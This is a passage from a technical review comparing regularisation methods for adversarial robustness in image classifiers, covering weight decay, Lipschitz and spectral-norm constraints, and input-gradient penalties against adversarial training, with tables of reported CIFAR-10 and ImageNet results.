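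Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network with small weights can't represent a function that correctly classifies whole regions around the training images. Bietti and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raised the product of the layers' spectral norms is consistent with this. Vardi and colleagues' example is a simple illustration of how this could happen, since its robust solution also needs larger parameters. But Xiao and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

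A larger product also does not mean the network is more sensitive near the data, because one layer can undo another's stretching. But the comparison does show that adversarial training is not a hidden form of weight decay in these networks.

### Weight decay as an aid to adversarial training

Weight decay is more useful in combination with adversarial training, where it mainly limits robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, a network becomes less accurate on attacked test images late in training, even as it continues to improve on attacked training images. In Xiao and colleagues' VGG-19, the error under attack was 0.02% on the training images and 58.92% on the test images. Weight decay reduced this kind of gap, but too much of it raised the error on both sets.

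Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found the same trade-off in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD. With weak weight decay, accuracy on attacked validation images peaked and then fell. Strong weight decay prevented the fall, but the network fitted the attacked training images poorly and was less robust overall. Even the best fixed value left some overfitting.

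They proposed changing the strength of the weight decay at every update. Each update combines a step that reduces the classification loss with a step that shrinks the weights, and their method holds the ratio of the two steps constant:

$$\lambda_t=\rho\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|_2}{\|w\|_2}$$

Here ρ is the chosen ratio, and the gradient is of the classification loss with respect to the weights. If the weights have length 10 and the gradient has length 1, a ratio of 0.02 gives a weight decay λ of 0.002. If the gradient later shrinks to 0.1, λ falls to 0.0002. The penalty therefore gets stronger as the loss gets steeper. The method averages λ over recent updates to keep it stable.

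| Data set | Best fixed weight decay, AutoAttack accuracy | Adaptive weight decay, AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% | 27.15% |
| TinyImageNet | 16.73% | 19.74% |
| SVHN | 44.16% | 47.10% |

All the networks in the table were trained on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the gain in robustness did not reduce clean accuracy, which rose from 84.31% to 87.08%. The gains are large for a change that adds almost no computation, but Ghiasi and colleagues did not test the method as a replacement for adversarial training.

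The adaptive method also reduced the length of the weight vector on CIFAR-10 from 35.58 to 7.11. Smaller weights therefore went with better robustness among adversarially trained networks, although Xiao and colleagues found that these networks have larger weights than standard ones. The two findings are compatible if fitting attacked images requires larger weights, but weights beyond that size mostly serve to memorize the training set. It is hard to tell how much the smaller weights themselves contributed to robustness, because WideResNets normally use batch normalization, which cancels changes in the scale of the weights, and much of the reduction may be such a change.

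## Whether spectral-norm penalties and Lipschitz constraints come closer

Weight decay penalizes the sum of a weight matrix's squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, so it shrinks the matrix in every direction. A spectral penalty acts only on the largest singular value. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato argued that a network trained with the spectral penalty should become less sensitive to changes in its input while losing less information about that input than it would under weight decay.

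The idea is as old as research on adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues treated a network as a chain of operators and bounded how much each could amplify a perturbation, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a layer of weights, this is the spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so

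$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\le\;\|W_L\|_2\cdot\|W_{L-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2$$

Limiting every layer therefore limits the whole network, at every input.

### Parseval networks

Szegedy and colleagues did not test the idea, but *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) turned it into a training method. After each ordinary update, the method takes one small step to reduce ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when all the singular values of W equal 1. It also replaces the sums in residual networks with weighted averages, which do not amplify perturbations.

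Wide residual networks were tested on CIFAR-10 against FGSM attacks. When the perturbation was about 1% of the image's norm, a standard network was 76.6% accurate, a Parseval network 81.8% and an adversarially trained one 86.8%. At about 2%, the Parseval network was hardly better than the standard one (69.1% and 67.2%), while the adversarially trained network reached 84.9%. FGSM is a weak, one-step attack, and the adversarial training also used one-step attacks, which probably inflated its scores.

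In a smaller, fully connected network, Parseval training gave about as much robustness to FGSM, a weak attack, as adversarial training did, but the hidden layers were very different. Cisse and colleagues found that 99% of the variance in the third hidden layer's activity lay in 81.9% of all directions for the Parseval network, 0.4% for the adversarially trained network and 0.5% for one trained with weight decay. The high Parseval figure is expected, because the method keeps weights nearly orthogonal, which preserves most directions.

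### How loose the bound is

If each of a network's twenty layers has a spectral norm of 1.5, the bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. The bound is the same whether the network stretches perturbations near the data by a factor of 3,000 or 2. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output lies in the direction the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU zeroes any part of it. Reducing every norm to 1.02 would lower the bound to about 1.5. But as with weight decay, a network without biases could achieve this just by rescaling its weights, which would not change its decisions.

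Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, calculated the product for several image classifiers and got values between 10¹² and 10²³. The steepest slope they measured at any CIFAR-10 test image was 13.7 for an undefended 34-layer network. The true Lipschitz constant must be at least that large, and could be larger because the network may be steeper away from the test images. Even so, with a gap this wide, the bound gives almost no information about robustness.

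The product of spectral norms is a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant even before training starts. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that in wide random networks without bias terms, the true Lipschitz constant grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the depth. Going from one hidden layer to twenty roughly doubles this factor. Each square weight matrix in such a network has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product for twenty of them is about a billion.

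### Steep transitions between classes

A small example illustrates Roth and colleagues' objection that a global penalty discourages sharp transitions between classes. Suppose the classes are at −0.5 and 0.5 on a line, with target scores of −1 and 1. One classifier rises evenly with a slope of 2. Another is flat around each class and rises with a slope of 10 between −0.1 and 0.1. If an attacker can move an input by 0.4, the flat classifier still has a margin of 1, but the even one has only 0.2. Adversarial training favors the flat classifier because its loss under attack is lower. A penalty on the slope at the data also favors it, since its slope there is zero. A global penalty favors the even classifier because its maximum slope is 2 rather than 10.

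Finlay and colleagues describe the same difference, explaining that the gradient penalty implicit in adversarial training is an average, which allows a few large gradients, whereas a Lipschitz penalty depends only on the largest one.

But neither classifier in the example makes a mistake under attack. Sharp transitions are needed for a low loss under attack, but not for robust decisions. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved this in general in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. If examples of different classes are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly under any perturbation smaller than c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.392 away in the maximum norm, so a classifier with a small Lipschitz constant could in principle withstand changes of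 about 50/255, six times the usual budget. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that the function in their proof, which puts a small bump around each example, would generalize badly, but it does show that a small global Lipschitz constant is compatible with robustness.

### What a penalized ReLU network cannot represent

ReLU networks with a small product of norms cannot represent many of these slowly changing functions. Huster and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product. The penalty enlarged the perturbations that they could prove harmless, but strengthening it lowered clean accuracy and eventually brought no further gain. Adding layers helped little. The results were just as limited on the training images, which suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data.

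They found that the restriction affects even functions as simple as the absolute value, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the maximum norm, the first layer has a norm of 1 and the second a norm of 2, so the product of the norms only bounds the slope at 2.

No other arrangement of ReLU layers gives a smaller product of norms. Huster and colleagues added up all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the size of the slope at both ends, and proved that this total is at most twice the product of the layers' norms. For the absolute value, the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product must be at least 2. For a zigzag that turns ten times between slopes of 1 and −1, the total is 22, so the product must be at least 11, even though the zigzag is no steeper anywhere. A penalty on the product therefore discourages bends as well as steepness,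 and a classifier for complicated data needs many bends.

Replacing the product with a tighter bound that treats two layers jointly reduced the problem. The network could then represent the absolute value with a bound of 1, and certified robustness on MNIST improved.

### Building the constraint into the network

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, found that ReLU activations limit the functions a norm-constrained network can represent. An inactive ReLU blocks the gradient, and layers with a norm of at most 1 cannot restore the lost length. They proved that a ReLU network with such layers must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

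Their replacement, GroupSort, sorts the values within small groups of units. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. A network with GroupSort can compute |x| exactly using two weight matrices with a spectral norm of 1. The first layer turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. With ReLU instead, weights of the same size give only |x|/2. Anil and colleagues combined GroupSort with orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal 1.

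If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L and its highest score exceeds the next by a margin M, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below M/(L√2) can change its prediction. Without L, the margin is a poor measure of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, was guaranteed to keep its prediction on the same image under any perturbation shorter than 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

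The constraint does not make the margins large, so these networks also need a suitable loss. A common choice is a hinge loss, which penalizes every example whose margin is too small to guarantee the desired distance. Brau and colleagues note that without such a loss, the guarantees are correct but close to zero.

Anil and colleagues compared this approach with PGD training on MNIST, using the same small architecture and maximum-norm attacks. The constrained networks were trained without adversarial examples, but they were more accurate than the PGD-trained ones under large perturbations. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training needs bigger networks to do well. The comparison therefore favours the constraint.

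### Saliency maps of 1-Lipschitz networks

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's score, and is usually the absolute value of the input gradient. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied these maps in networks trained with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. For two classes with labels y = ±1, the loss is

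$$\mathbb{E}_{y=-1}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y=+1}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;m-y f(x))\big]$$

The first two terms widen the gap between the classes' average scores, and the last is a hinge loss with margin m. A 1-Lipschitz function can widen the gap only by rising at the maximum allowed rate from one class to the other. Serrurier and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, the gradient at an image points along the line between that image and its counterpart in the other class. If the classes are separate and m is small enough, the score also equals the distance to the decision boundary, so an image with a score of 0.3 reaches the boundary after moving 0.3 against the gradient. The smallest adversarial perturbation is then a first step towards a real image of the other class.

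On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues' constrained ResNet-50 was 67% accurate and a version with twice as many parameters was 70% accurate, compared with 75% for an unconstrained ResNet-50. The constrained networks' saliency maps concentrated on the object and were less noisy. To test whether the highlighted pixels mattered, Serrurier and colleagues replaced pixels with noise and correlated the drop in the score with the map's values. The correlation was 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. For photographs of cats and dogs, the difference was small (0.091 and 0.080).

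They also compared the maps with ClickMe, a record of which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images people find important. The constrained networks' maps matched it better than the maps from any of more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained specifically to match what people find important.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the constraint, because the unconstrained networks also had a different loss, ReLU instead of GroupSort, and batch normalization. The constraint alone can't be sufficient. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions or the direction of its gradients, so a noisy saliency map stays just as noisy. The transport loss alone isn't sufficient either, since an unconstrained network that fits its training data could lower it without limit by scaling up its scores. Once the constraint fixes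 the scale, moving the boundary away from the data lowers the loss.

But the transport loss may not be essential. Anil and colleagues found that a Lipschitz-constrained digit classifier had interpretable gradients without it, though they judged this by eye. Serrurier and colleagues compared the maps' quality only with that of maps from unconstrained networks, so their results do not show that the constraint produces the same features as adversarial training.

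### Certified accuracy and adversarial training

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound (*LiST*, 2026). Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) compared recent methods on CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm, including their own network, LipNeXt, which keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training.

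| Method | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal layers (Cayley), 2021 | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), 2022 | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Orthogonal layers (BRONet), 2025 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
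| Orthogonal layers (Cayley) | Yes | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| Penalty on the product of the blocks' Lipschitz constants | Yes | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
| LipNeXt, larger version | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

Hu and colleagues did not include adversarial training, but earlier results allow a rough comparison. The ResNet-18 that Ganz and colleagues trained adversarially in the Euclidean norm was 60.8% accurate under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5. It should do at least as well at 108/255 (about 0.42), since a smaller budget makes attacks harder. The best certified accuracy at 108/255 without generated images is 49.0%, from a network with much lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore seems to be ahead by about 12 points or more, though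 some of the gap may arise because certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness.

The guarantees also depend on correct software. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and makes the guaranteed distance too large. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although many of them had adversarial examples within the certified distance.

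The penalty in the table lowers a product of Lipschitz constants, much as the global spectral penalty does, and comes within half a point of the built-in Cayley constraint at every budget. In the matched CIFAR-10 test of Roth and colleagues, by contrast, the global spectral penalty hardly improved robustness. The results most likely differ because the newer method uses an architecture designed to keep the product close to the true constant, and a loss that favors margins large enough to certify. So the original penalty probably failed because its bound was loose and its loss did not include the bound. This suggests that spectral control itself can make a network robust, though not yet as robust as adversarial training does.

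## Whether penalising the input gradient matches adversarial training

An input-gradient penalty acts only at the training images, unlike a global spectral penalty. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it on a network with smooth activation functions and came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet. For years before that, researchers had thought the penalty clearly inferior to adversarial training.

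### Double backpropagation and weak attacks

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the input gradient penalty in the early 1990s to help networks generalize, and called the method double backpropagation. A first backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The penalty depends on that gradient, so a second pass differentiates through the first to compute how each weight affects the penalty.

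Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested an input-gradient penalty as a defence on small images of digits, house numbers and letters. Against FGSM examples made to fool other networks, the penalised networks generally did better than adversarially trained ones when the perturbation was larger than in training. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. The adversarial training in this comparison was weak because it relied on one-step attacks.

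They did find early evidence that the penalty affects features. When they attacked a penalized network until it mistook one digit for another, the altered image often looked like the second digit to people too.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first. The distilled networks' gradients were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero. FGSM then left the images unchanged, so the networks looked robust until Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked them with perturbations made for another network. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), such failures led researchers to adopt AutoAttack. The failures also made researchers wary of any defence that worked by making gradients small.

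Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalized the whole Jacobian of the logits in a second phase of training. They proved that, to first order, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class is at least the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. This bound resembles the guarantee for Lipschitz networks but is only approximate, because it uses the slope at a single image. Their networks withstood FGSM and DeepFool (which repeatedly treats the network as linear) better than adversarially trained networks did. However, both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and the adversarial training followed the early method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

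The first serious comparison came from Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. They conceded that the penalty had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and argued that it could be. To avoid double backpropagation, they estimated the size of the gradient from two values of the loss:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2\;\approx\;\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

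Here d is the direction of the gradient, scaled to length one, and h is a step of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

They attacked each network in four ways, one of which used no gradients, and counted the most successful attack on each image. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation for these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
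|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman called the penalty competitive because it was about five points behind and took less than half the time. But adversarial training at 2/255 was better on all three accuracy measures, so the penalty's only advantage over it was speed. On ImageNet, the top-five accuracy of their most strongly penalized ResNet-50 was 89.7% on clean images but only 4.1% at 8/255. They lacked the resources to train an adversarial network on ImageNet for comparison.

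### The ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a simple form of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{\text{CE}}\,L(x,y)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{GN}}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

The budget ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. With equal weights, the formula would be proportional to the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss at this budget. The chosen weights, λ_CE = 0.8 and λ_GN = 1.2, make the penalty 1.5 times as strong relative to the clean loss, so the formula is instead proportional to the first-order estimate for a budget of 6/255.

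A Swin-B already trained to classify ImageNet was trained for another 100 epochs. For comparison, the same starting network was trained on three-step PGD examples, using the best published recipe at the time.

| Training of Swin-B on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
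| Adversarial, three PGD steps at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The input-gradient penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The two robust networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, so the comparison is fair in that respect. A batch of images took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds it took with adversarial training. Raising λ_GN to 1.4 and lowering λ_CE to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about one and a half points.

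Because the penalty makes gradients small, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for gradient masking. AutoAttack already includes an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised the success rate by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalized network was 63.6% accurate against perturbations made for the adversarially trained network and 54% accurate against perturbations made with 100 PGD steps on its own gradients. If its own gradients were useless to an attacker, the perturbations made for the other network should have lowered its accuracy more than those made with its own gradients.

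They also trained a Swin-B on one-step attacks, which, like the penalty, need a single input gradient per image. It overfitted catastrophically. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.8% under PGD. The penalized network did not overfit this way. These results weaken the argument from the power method that a single gradient misses too much to make a network robust.

### Why smooth activations matter

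The formula is nearly the same as earlier ones, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the architecture was responsible. Swin-B uses GeLU, an activation function shaped like ReLU but with a smooth bend at zero instead of a corner. To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GeLU or the similar SiLU and retrained it briefly to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty or with adversarial training.

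| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack at 4/255 | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed under the penalty. This suggests that the optimization failed, since a network that had only learned less robust features should still classify clean images well.

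A network with a single hidden unit illustrates the problem. Suppose its output is ReLU(x + b) and the input is x = 0. The slope of the output with respect to x is 1 if b is 0.1 and 0 if b is −0.1, so lowering b from 0.1 to −0.1 would remove the slope. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero at both values, so gradient descent on a slope penalty does not change b. With GeLU, the slope falls gradually from 0.58 to 0.42 over the same range. Its derivative with respect to b is 0.79 at b = 0.1, so gradient descent lowers b.

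In a deep ReLU network, double backpropagation can still shrink the weights of the active units, but it ignores how the input gradient can jump when units switch on or off, and each update may switch many of them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue more generally that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the input gradient of a ReLU network, because that gradient is not differentiable everywhere. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it uses the input gradient only to choose a perturbation, then holds the perturbed image fixed and differentiates the loss once with respect to the weights.

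The penalty can sometimes work with ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman obtained their CIFAR-10 results with them, perhaps because comparing the loss at two points captured some of the units that switch on or off between those points. The ResNet experiment tested only one training recipe. Even smooth networks collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes, so poor settings may explain some of the earlier failures too.

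### Comparing the gradients

The input gradients of the two robust Swin-B networks look much alike, and both resemble the photograph. To measure the resemblance to the photograph, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed how sharply each image changes at each pixel, then correlated the logarithm of this quantity with the logarithm of the gradient's size there. The correlation was about +0.56 for both robust networks and −0.45 for the standard one. The standard network was therefore most sensitive in flat regions such as sky or walls, and the robust ones along edges.

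The agreement is striking but coarse. Two networks could both score well even if one responded to the outline of a dog and the other to the pattern of the carpet under it. Correlating the two networks' gradients with each other would have been a stricter test.

Closer measurements showed differences between the two networks' gradients. On clean images that it misclassified, the adversarially trained network nearly always had large gradients, while the penalized network often had small ones. The adversarially trained network's gradients were also sparser, meaning more of their entries were close to zero. Almost all the extra near-zero entries were in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this may be related to how cameras record colour, but they could not test the idea without unprocessed photographs.

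These differences probably matter little for robustness. An image the network already gets wrong counts as an error whatever its gradient, although the penalty may be partly wasted on flattening the loss at such images. The extra near-zero entries are thousands of times smaller than the average entry, so an attacker gains almost nothing from them in either network. Doubling the penalty on the green channel lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 51.66% to 51.38%.

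It is less clear whether the two methods produce the same representations. The green channel result may indicate that the two networks use colour differently, and these measurements don't rule that out. The difference on misclassified images also matters in practice, because a large gradient is a more reliable warning of a mistake in the adversarially trained network than in the penalised one.

### Penalties on the gradient's direction

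Ganz and colleagues had made networks more robust by training them to have image-like gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a similar approach on ImageNet, rewarding the network when the gradient of a class's logit pointed in the same direction as the map of the image's edges, regardless of the gradient's length. For each image, they drew the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probabilities. This edge regularization produced a Swin-B with a clean accuracy of 76.80% and a robust accuracy of 35.02%, about 60% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

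They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity itself causes robustness, but two failed variants complicate the claim. When they tried to align the loss gradient with the edges, training made no progress. When they aligned only the absolute values of the logit's gradient, the network was not robust even though the gradient followed the edges. The gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

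A less perceptual explanation for the success is also possible. The edge map is the same whichever class is drawn. If every likely class's logit rises in the same direction, a perturbation in that direction raises them together and may leave their order unchanged. The loss gradient depends on differences between the logits, so the shared part would largely cancel. This would fit another of their measurements, in which the edge-regularized network's correlation with edges was 0.61 for the logit's gradient but only 0.39 for the loss gradient. In the other robust networks, the two correlations were nearly equal.

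Ganz and colleagues gave each class its own target, so this explanation fits their results less well. Their method worked particularly well on a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With targets from a diffusion model, the transformer was 85.75% accurate on clean images and 61.02% under AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, compared with 72.81% and 42.99% for adversarial training. Transformers are hard to train adversarially on so few images, which explains part of the difference. Smooth activations may explain another part, since the method has to differentiate the input gradient.

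The penalty gave weaker protection on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under Euclidean attacks was 29.25% with the penalty, close to the 30.51% with adversarial training. Under maximum-norm attacks at 8/255, it was only 8.24%, compared with 14.63% for a network trained on such attacks. On TinyImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy under Euclidean attacks to 25.21%, from 2.37% with standard training, but accuracy under maximum-norm attacks was only 5.50%.

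Neither experiment separates the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size, because a penalty on direction may also shrink the gradient. Noack, Ahern and colleagues came closer in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They aligned the gradient of the correct class's logit with a map taken from another network, and also penalised the gradient's length. To make the maps cleaner, they averaged the other network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image. They tuned the networks in each group to have roughly the same loss on clean validation images.

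| Training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD, 4/255 | 40-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Aligned with maps from a standard network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Aligned with shuffled maps from a robust network | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Aligned with maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm, 80/255 | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

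The Jacobian penalty produced smaller Jacobians than alignment did, but less robustness. The Jacobian's direction therefore affects robustness in a way that its size, at least as this penalty measures it, does not capture.

Some of alignment's advantage over the Jacobian penalty may come from the choice of norm. The absolute entries of a gradient of Euclidean length 1 sum to about 55 if it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but to about 17 if it is concentrated on 300 values along the edges. A maximum-norm attacker can do only a third as much damage in the second case. Consistent with this, alignment gained 14 points over the Jacobian penalty against maximum-norm attacks at 4/255, but only five against Euclidean attacks at 80/255. A penalty on the sum of absolute entries, as in the ImageNet experiment, would already favour such concentration.

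The robust maps also came from an adversarially trained network, so they may have passed on what that network had learned. Noack and colleagues reply that cleaner maps worked better than the robust network's raw gradients, which reached 39.93% at 4/255. Either way, their method cannot replace adversarial training, because it needs an adversarially trained network.

### Why the gap grows with the budget

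On ImageNet, the penalty trailed adversarial training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap widened at larger budgets but stayed below ten points. The results at small budgets may overstate how well the penalty compares, because the adversarial network was trained for 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if trained with a smaller perturbation budget.

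A widening gap is what one would expect if the penalty controls the loss at each image but not further away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the shape of the loss around validation images:

| Average for Swin-B | Standard | Input-gradient penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
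| Curvature relative to gradient length | about 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Local linearity error within 4/255 | 0.0036 | 0.000019 | 0.000008 |

The first three rows describe the loss at the image itself, where the two robust networks have almost the same values. The penalty reduced curvature a millionfold even though it has no curvature term, perhaps because a gradient that changes quickly is hard to keep small across many similar images. The last row compares the loss at random points within the budget with a straight-line prediction, and the error was more than twice as large for the penalized network as for the adversarially trained one.

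The difference is clearer when a clean image is gradually changed into its attacked version. On the clean image, the penalized network has a slightly lower loss than the adversarially trained one. As the image changes, the penalized network's curvature rises sharply, its gradient grows faster, and its loss becomes the higher of the two. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network overfits to clean images in this respect.

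An older result from Jakubovitz and Giryes, who measured Jacobians on MNIST, is consistent with this. The penalty reduced the Jacobians' average size at clean images from 0.14 to 0.03, but the size was 75% larger at images attacked with DeepFool than at clean ones. Adversarial training did not reduce the size at clean images, but the size was only 1% larger at attacked ones. The perturbations differ in length between networks, so the percentages allow only a rough comparison.

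One remedy is to measure the gradient at altered images. Adding Gaussian noise to the images before computing the penalty raised robust accuracy on ImageNet only from 51.66% to 52.04%, after ten epochs of further training. Random noise rarely lies in the directions where the loss curves most. Computing the penalty at attacked images gave 56.49%, but that network started from the adversarially trained one, which already had 56.12%. This method also brings back adversarial training's inner search for attacks.

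Another is to penalize curvature directly. ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this without derivatives with respect to the input. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, the method picks two random points x_a and x_b within the budget and a third point x_c between them, a fraction α of the way from x_a to x_b. It then penalizes

$$\big|\,L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\,\big|^2$$

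The penalty is zero if the loss is a straight line between the two points. If the loss has constant curvature c and the points are r apart, the quantity inside the bars is cr²/8 at the midpoint. The penalty needs only three forward passes, and because it compares values of the loss, the corners of ReLU should cause fewer problems for it than for double backpropagation. But the penalty is also zero when the line is steep, so ELLE cannot make a network robust by itself. Its main use is to prevent catastrophic overfitting in one-step adversarial training.

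Penalties that compute second derivatives need more computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, say that controlling input curvature explicitly often takes four times as much computation as standard training, which would cancel the input-gradient penalty's speed advantage. They propose using a larger learning rate to reduce curvature with little extra computation. They tested whether this keeps explanations of a network's predictions stable under attack, but not whether it keeps the predictions correct.

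Other recent penalties have not been shown to match adversarial training either. The penalty Johnson and Rim tested on handwritten digits also fell behind as perturbations grew, and matched even three-step adversarial training only for perturbations up to 2% of the image's length. Tsyganov and colleagues used attacks too weak to show how their Jacobian penalty compares with adversarial training.

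The near-match on ImageNet still appears to rest on one group's experiments. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet at 8/255, where the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and adversarial training gave 42.05%. The penalized network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. A stronger penalty might therefore have narrowed the gap in robustness, but the adversarially trained network is also a weak baseline, since a similar one trained by Ganz and colleagues was about 13 points more accurate on clean images and only about four points less robust.

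## Theories of how adversarial training alters hidden features

The near-match on ImageNet does not show whether the hidden features match too. Two mathematical theories agree that adversarial training changes a network's hidden units but disagree about how. A third result describes a setting in which the hidden units do not need to change.

### Why models with fixed features cannot settle the matter

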